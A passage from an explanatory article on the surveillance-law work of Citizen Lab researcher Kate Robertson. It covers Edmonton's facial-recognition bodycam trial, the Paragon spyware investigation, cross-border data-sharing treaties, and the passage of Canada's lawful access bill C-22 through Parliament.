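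Alberta's information and privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, objected to how the trial began. Her office received the force's privacy impact assessment on 2 December, the day of the public announcement and one day before the cameras went out, which left her no realistic chance to influence the trial. McLeod said the police needed her approval first, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police said they did not need it at the trial stage. In a CBC report quoted by the blog Pixel Envy in *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam Deployment*, they said they were seeking her "feedback". Robertson and her co-authors had recommended in 2020 that police consult privacy commissioners before using any tool that could impair Charter rights.

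Axon had declined to name the company behind the face-matching software. In April 2026, CBC News reported in *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information on Canada-first AI facial recognition* that documents identified it as Corsight AI, an Israeli firm whose technology has reportedly been used for mass surveillance in Gaza. A "critical fault" had stopped the matching for a week. The force asked for three more weeks in January, but it is unclear whether it got them, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Police in Essex, England, had paused their use of Corsight's software after an initial assessment warned of possible demographic bias.

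Robertson told the CBC that the Edmonton police trial was probably "the most high risk algorithmic surveillance program" she had observed in Canada, a comment the Citizen Lab republished in *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). She also argued that the trial had no legal basis. Ben Henderson, who chairs the civilian Edmonton Police Commission, disagreed. The commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection, because the trial was only meant to collect data for further assessment. In its privacy assessment, the force acknowledged that the Charter limits the collection of biometric data but argued that strict controls would make the cameras lawful.

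The trial had no live alerts, so a match could not lead an officer to stop someone. The 2020 argument about liberty would apply only if the force switched the alerts on. The privacy argument applied from the first day, because to look for about 7,000 people, the software had to analyse the faces of others who came into view, who could include victims, witnesses and passers-by. Henderson's answer does not resolve this objection, because the force was already collecting and analysing those faces during the test.

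In April 2026 McLeod was still reviewing the project. Henderson said he expected the police to issue a report on the trial before taking further action.

Edmonton's police have also adopted other tools. In 2020 they were only considering facial recognition for still images. They now use it to compare photographs and security camera footage of suspects with their mug shots, and to check the identity of people in custody who may have given false information. Only a small group of trained technicians can run the searches. In October 2026, Boothby reported in *Edmonton police using AI tool to monitor public's social media* that the force was using AI software called Zencity to follow what residents say online, which the police described as a way to gather feedback and improve public trust. Whether the authors would want a judge to authorise this probably depends on whether officers can trace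 the comments to individual people.

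## What does Robertson work on now?

As a senior research associate, Robertson publishes research, gives evidence to parliamentary committees and speaks to the press about surveillance. Her Citizen Lab biography lists emerging technologies, cybersecurity and transnational law enforcement among her subjects. Her main publications since 2025 cover police spyware, data sharing with foreign authorities, and lawful access (laws that let police and security agencies obtain communications and data from service providers). She still follows algorithmic policing, and has discussed it in her comments on the Edmonton trial and her criticism of the latest lawful access bill.

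Robertson also works on cybersecurity law. She told a House of Commons committee that Bill C-26, which would have let the government impose cybersecurity rules on telecoms companies, needed amendments to add constitutional safeguards. She wrote the accompanying brief with Lina Li of McGill University's law faculty. In December 2024 she sent a Senate committee a submission on the bill, according to the Citizen Lab (2024). On 25 May 2026 she testified before that committee on Bill C-8, a later cybersecurity bill.

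### Police spyware

The Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) investigates Paragon Solutions, a company founded in Israel that sells spyware called Graphite to governments. Robertson co-wrote the report with Bill Marczak, John Scott-Railton, Astrid Perry, Rebekah Brown, Bahr Abdul Razzak, Siena Anstis and Ronald Deibert. Most of it is technical, covering Paragon's servers and the phones of people targeted with spyware. The shorter legal material covers Canadian court records and the lack of Canadian rules on spyware. The report does not list individual contributions, but Deibert, in *Paragon's Spyware*, credited Marczak with leading the technical investigation and Robertson with leading the work on spyware among Ontario police forces.

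The technical work began with a tip about one server. Servers identify themselves with digital certificates, and the ones on this server had unusual features. The researchers searched for the same features and found 150 related certificates, then a second group of servers that seemed to be on the premises of Paragon and its customers. One address in Israel returned a web page titled "Paragon". The researchers considered this strong circumstantial evidence and identified suspected customers in six countries, including Canada.

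They shared the results with Meta, which owns WhatsApp. WhatsApp blocked a Paragon attack that needed no click from the victim, and notified about 90 account holders. The Citizen Lab later found traces of Graphite on the phones of two Italians whose organisation rescues migrants at sea.

The suspected Canadian customer's internet address belonged to an entity registered as "Integrated Communications". The researchers found five more Canadian registrations under that name, all in Ontario, and one gave the address of the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) headquarters. Others led to what looked like a strip mall, a brewery and an apartment. The customer's registration and the one at the police headquarters shared only a name, and the Citizen Lab called the OPP a potential customer. The Record overstated the link in a story copied in the AI Incident Database, *Canadian provincial police appear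 to be using advanced commercial spyware* (2025), which reported that the customer's internet address matched the headquarters. The force did not deny the allegation, according to the news story *Israeli spyware may have been used by Ontario police, report alleges*.

The court records are firmer evidence that Ontario police use spyware. In a 2019 investigation, the OPP infected a phone with spyware belonging to the RCMP. The RCMP has admitted using such tools in 32 investigations between 2017 and 2022. A 2023 warrant application showed that Toronto's police had obtained their own spyware and wanted to use it to intercept encrypted messages. The authors also learned informally of court cases in which the York, Hamilton and Peel police had spyware or had sought permission to use it. None of this links any of these forces to Paragon, because the RCMP would not name its supplier and the source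 of Toronto's software is unknown.

The authors overstated one finding from the Citizen Lab's 2020 study. They wrote that the study had reported that the OPP developed software to copy messages from private chat rooms and used it without a judge's authorisation, but the study had been much more tentative.

Robertson developed the legal argument in *Canada's outdated laws leave spyware oversight dangerously weak*, a July 2025 Policy Options article she wrote with Song-Ly Tran, a McGill law graduate and legal extern at the Citizen Lab. They mainly criticised Part VI of the Criminal Code, the wiretap law Parliament adopted in the 1970s. Police can seek authorisation under it to investigate nearly 200 offences, including theft, mischief and possessing unstamped vaping products.

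The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body that advises on constitutional law, published minimum safeguards for spyware in 2024. It recommended that states use spyware only for a narrow set of serious offences, target only suspects, and protect groups such as journalists. Robertson and Tran found none of these limits in Canadian law, apart from some protection for lawyer-client communications. Part VI also sets no test for when police may choose spyware over a less intrusive tool. Robertson and Tran were describing what the law allows, and did not cite a case in which Canadian police had used spyware to investigate a minor offence.

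They also raised a problem that stricter warrants would not solve. Spyware exploits flaws in widely used phones, and police who buy it support an industry that profits from those flaws. Judges who authorise its use in a single case have no mandate to consider that wider risk. Ontario's privacy commissioner might, but none of the forces named in the Paragon report had consulted the commissioner's office.

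The article is more critical of wiretap law than Robertson was in 2020, when she and her co-authors treated that law as a model and wanted to extend its duty to report annually to Parliament. That duty had not prevented the RCMP from using spyware for years without explicitly notifying Parliament.

### Data requests from abroad

In June 2025 the federal government introduced Bill C-2, a border security bill that included new police powers to obtain data. Thirteen days later, Robertson argued in the Citizen Lab's *Unspoken Implications* (2025) that these powers could also help foreign police. She drew on two earlier analyses, one written with Verónica Arroyo for a government consultation in 2024 and the other with Cynthia Khoo in February 2025.

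Arroyo and Robertson had examined the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Police who need evidence from another country usually go through mutual legal assistance, in which that country's authorities handle the request under their own law. The protocol offers faster routes. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association wrote in a 2025 explainer that American demands for identifying data and metadata could become binding once a Canadian court approved them, without having to meet every Canadian standard. Canada has signed the protocol but not ratified it. Arroyo and Robertson advised against ratification, partly because countries could make secret agreements that remove the protocol's privacy safeguards.

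Khoo and Robertson had studied a possible agreement under the CLOUD Act, an American law that lets the United States make data-sharing deals with individual countries. Canada has been negotiating one since 2022. In a May 2026 article for The Walrus, Robertson explained that it would let American police send demands directly to Canadian technology companies. The website Unpublished reposted the article as *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him*.

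Khoo and Robertson's main objection was that the two countries protect privacy differently. Since the 1970s, American courts have generally held that people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party, such as a phone company, although the U.S. Supreme Court began to move away from this rule in 2018. Canadian courts have repeatedly rejected it. Bill C-2 would nonetheless have let police accept customer information without a warrant if a company volunteered it.

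The bill would also have let police demand, without a warrant, that anyone who serves the public say whether they had served a particular person. Robertson warned that a Canadian abortion clinic might have to answer such a demand, and that the answer could reach police in states such as Idaho or Tennessee.

Her evidence about the government's intentions is strongest for the protocol. At a June 2025 briefing, Justice Canada officials acknowledged that certain provisions of the bill were meant to let Canada ratify it. They said only that other cross-border tools were foreseeable. The connection to a CLOUD Act agreement is therefore an inference from the negotiations and from the overlap between the bill and the changes such an agreement would need.

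The officials said Parliament's treaty process would apply later, before ratification. Robertson replied that the government's own policy requires it to wait at least 21 sitting days before introducing a bill to implement a treaty. Otherwise, members of Parliament could vote on new powers without knowing how the government planned to use them.

She has made similar criticisms of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which Canada signed after opposing it. According to the Citizen Lab, she told Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor, in an interview that the convention is an agreement for cross-border surveillance and sharing electronic evidence, and that it has harmful implications around the world.

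### The lawful access bill

The government shelved Bill C-2 and introduced a revised version of its surveillance provisions as Bill C-22 on 12 March 2026. *(Un)Forced Errors* (Khoo, Israel and Robertson, 2026) analysed the new bill for the House of Commons public safety committee. Robertson's co-author Tamir Israel, who was CIPPIC's agent in *Mills*, now directs the CCLA's work on privacy and surveillance. The paper's core recommendation was to withdraw Part 2 of the bill. It also made 18 numbered recommendations, including 14 amendments to Part 2 offered only as a last resort. Another was that the committee stop studying Part 1 until the government explained its plans for the protocol and the CLOUD Act. In May 2026 two committee leaders in the US Congress had written to Canada's public safety minister that the CLOUD Act talks were still "ongoing".

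Part 2 would let the government order electronic service providers to build and maintain ways for police and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service to obtain data. The definition covers phone companies, messaging apps, and libraries or restaurants that offer Wi-Fi.

Under Bill C-22, the government could make providers keep metadata, such as who contacted whom and where their phones were. The bill excludes the content of messages, web browsing history and social media activity. The original bill allowed retention for up to a year, but the House of Commons cut this to six months, according to The Dispute Index's *Canada Bill C-22* (2026). Providers might also have to start collecting data they do not collect now.

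Police currently need a judge's order to make a company preserve existing data about a particular person for 90 days. The bill would let the government make the company keep data about every customer without a judge's order. Khoo and colleagues argued that this amounts to a seizure under section 8 of the Charter, even if nobody ever looks at the data. They cited a 2025 Alberta decision that a provincial law requiring the retention of personal information for police was unreasonable in the circumstances. The European Union's highest court has also ruled against indiscriminate retention several times. These rulings support their view that the scheme is "almost certainly unconstitutional", but no Canadian court has considered this bill.

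**Encryption.** A provider could refuse to do anything that would create a "systemic vulnerability", a weakness that poses a substantial risk of unauthorised access to secure information. Khoo and colleagues found gaps in this protection. The government could redefine key terms by regulation. The protection also covers only a provider's own service, so a Wi-Fi operator might have to develop a way to put spyware on the phones that connect to its network. And the protection might not prevent client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's phone, because the encryption stays intact.

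Police would still need a court order to use such a capability against someone. The authors worried that hackers could find and use it too. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to comply with the American wiretap law, it found a security flaw in every one. Robertson also warned of risks to Canada's national security in a Globe and Mail article and testified on the bill before the Senate's national security committee.

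Parts of the submission return to algorithmic policing. Khoo and colleagues thought that makers of AI chatbots could count as service providers and have to help police monitor their users, and that the government could order a system that combines live feeds from different camera companies for AI analysis, including facial recognition. Under Part 1, police need no warrant for publicly available information. Khoo and colleagues objected that Canadian courts have never treated public information as automatically outside section 8. Robertson made a similar argument in 2020 about the RCMP's monitoring of social media.

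### The case for the bill and the Senate's changes

Police organisations say they need the bill to investigate fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. Its supporters also point out that Canada is the only country among the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the G7 and the EU without a law imposing technical obligations on service providers, as Lyn, Reardon and Nesbitt noted in an analysis of the bill. That comparison supports having some law, but not necessarily one this broad. Within the Five Eyes, only Britain and Australia have laws close to the bill in breadth. The United States and New Zealand limit their requirements to telecoms wiretapping and do not require companies to retain data.

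On encryption, the government replies that the bill requires no backdoors, meaning built-in ways around a system's security. The House of Commons took the bill through committee, report stage and third reading all on 18 June 2026, with 30 minutes for detailed review in committee, according to Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee* (2026). Robertson and Deibert signed a joint statement against cutting off the debate, which the free-expression network IFEX published.

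The Senate committee adopted 11 amendments in November, eight of them with the government's support, Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. Geist is himself a critic of the bill. Two of the other three partly meet objections in the June submission:

| Issue | Request in the submission | Bill as the Senate passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | No mandatory retention, or at most 30 days for data that telecoms carriers already hold | Mandatory retention stays, including of data that providers do not collect now |
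| Encryption | No order may weaken or bypass any technical safeguard | Providers may refuse to create a "systemic vulnerability", which now has a tighter definition |
| Necessity | Government must show reasonable grounds to believe that each obligation is strictly necessary and proportionate | Cabinet or the minister must be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate |

A motion to reconsider limiting metadata retention to what providers already collect failed on a 6–6 tie. Public Safety officials had told senators that such a limit would undermine one of the bill's main goals, and gave cell tower signalling as an example of data they wanted kept. Their comments confirm that the government wants companies to keep data they do not keep now, as Robertson and her co-authors had warned.

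On 3 December 2026 the full Senate rejected, by 49 votes to 13, an amendment close to their request on encryption. Senator Yuen Pau Woo had proposed that Part 2 could not compel providers to decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. According to Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment threatened lawful access and was also unnecessary, because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. If the bill does leave such encryption alone, that part of the amendment would have taken no power away from the police.

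The Senate then passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the House of Commons, which had not voted on the amendments by 4 December. The government opposes the necessity test. In 2020, Robertson and her co-authors also included necessity and proportionality among their conditions for algorithmic policing.
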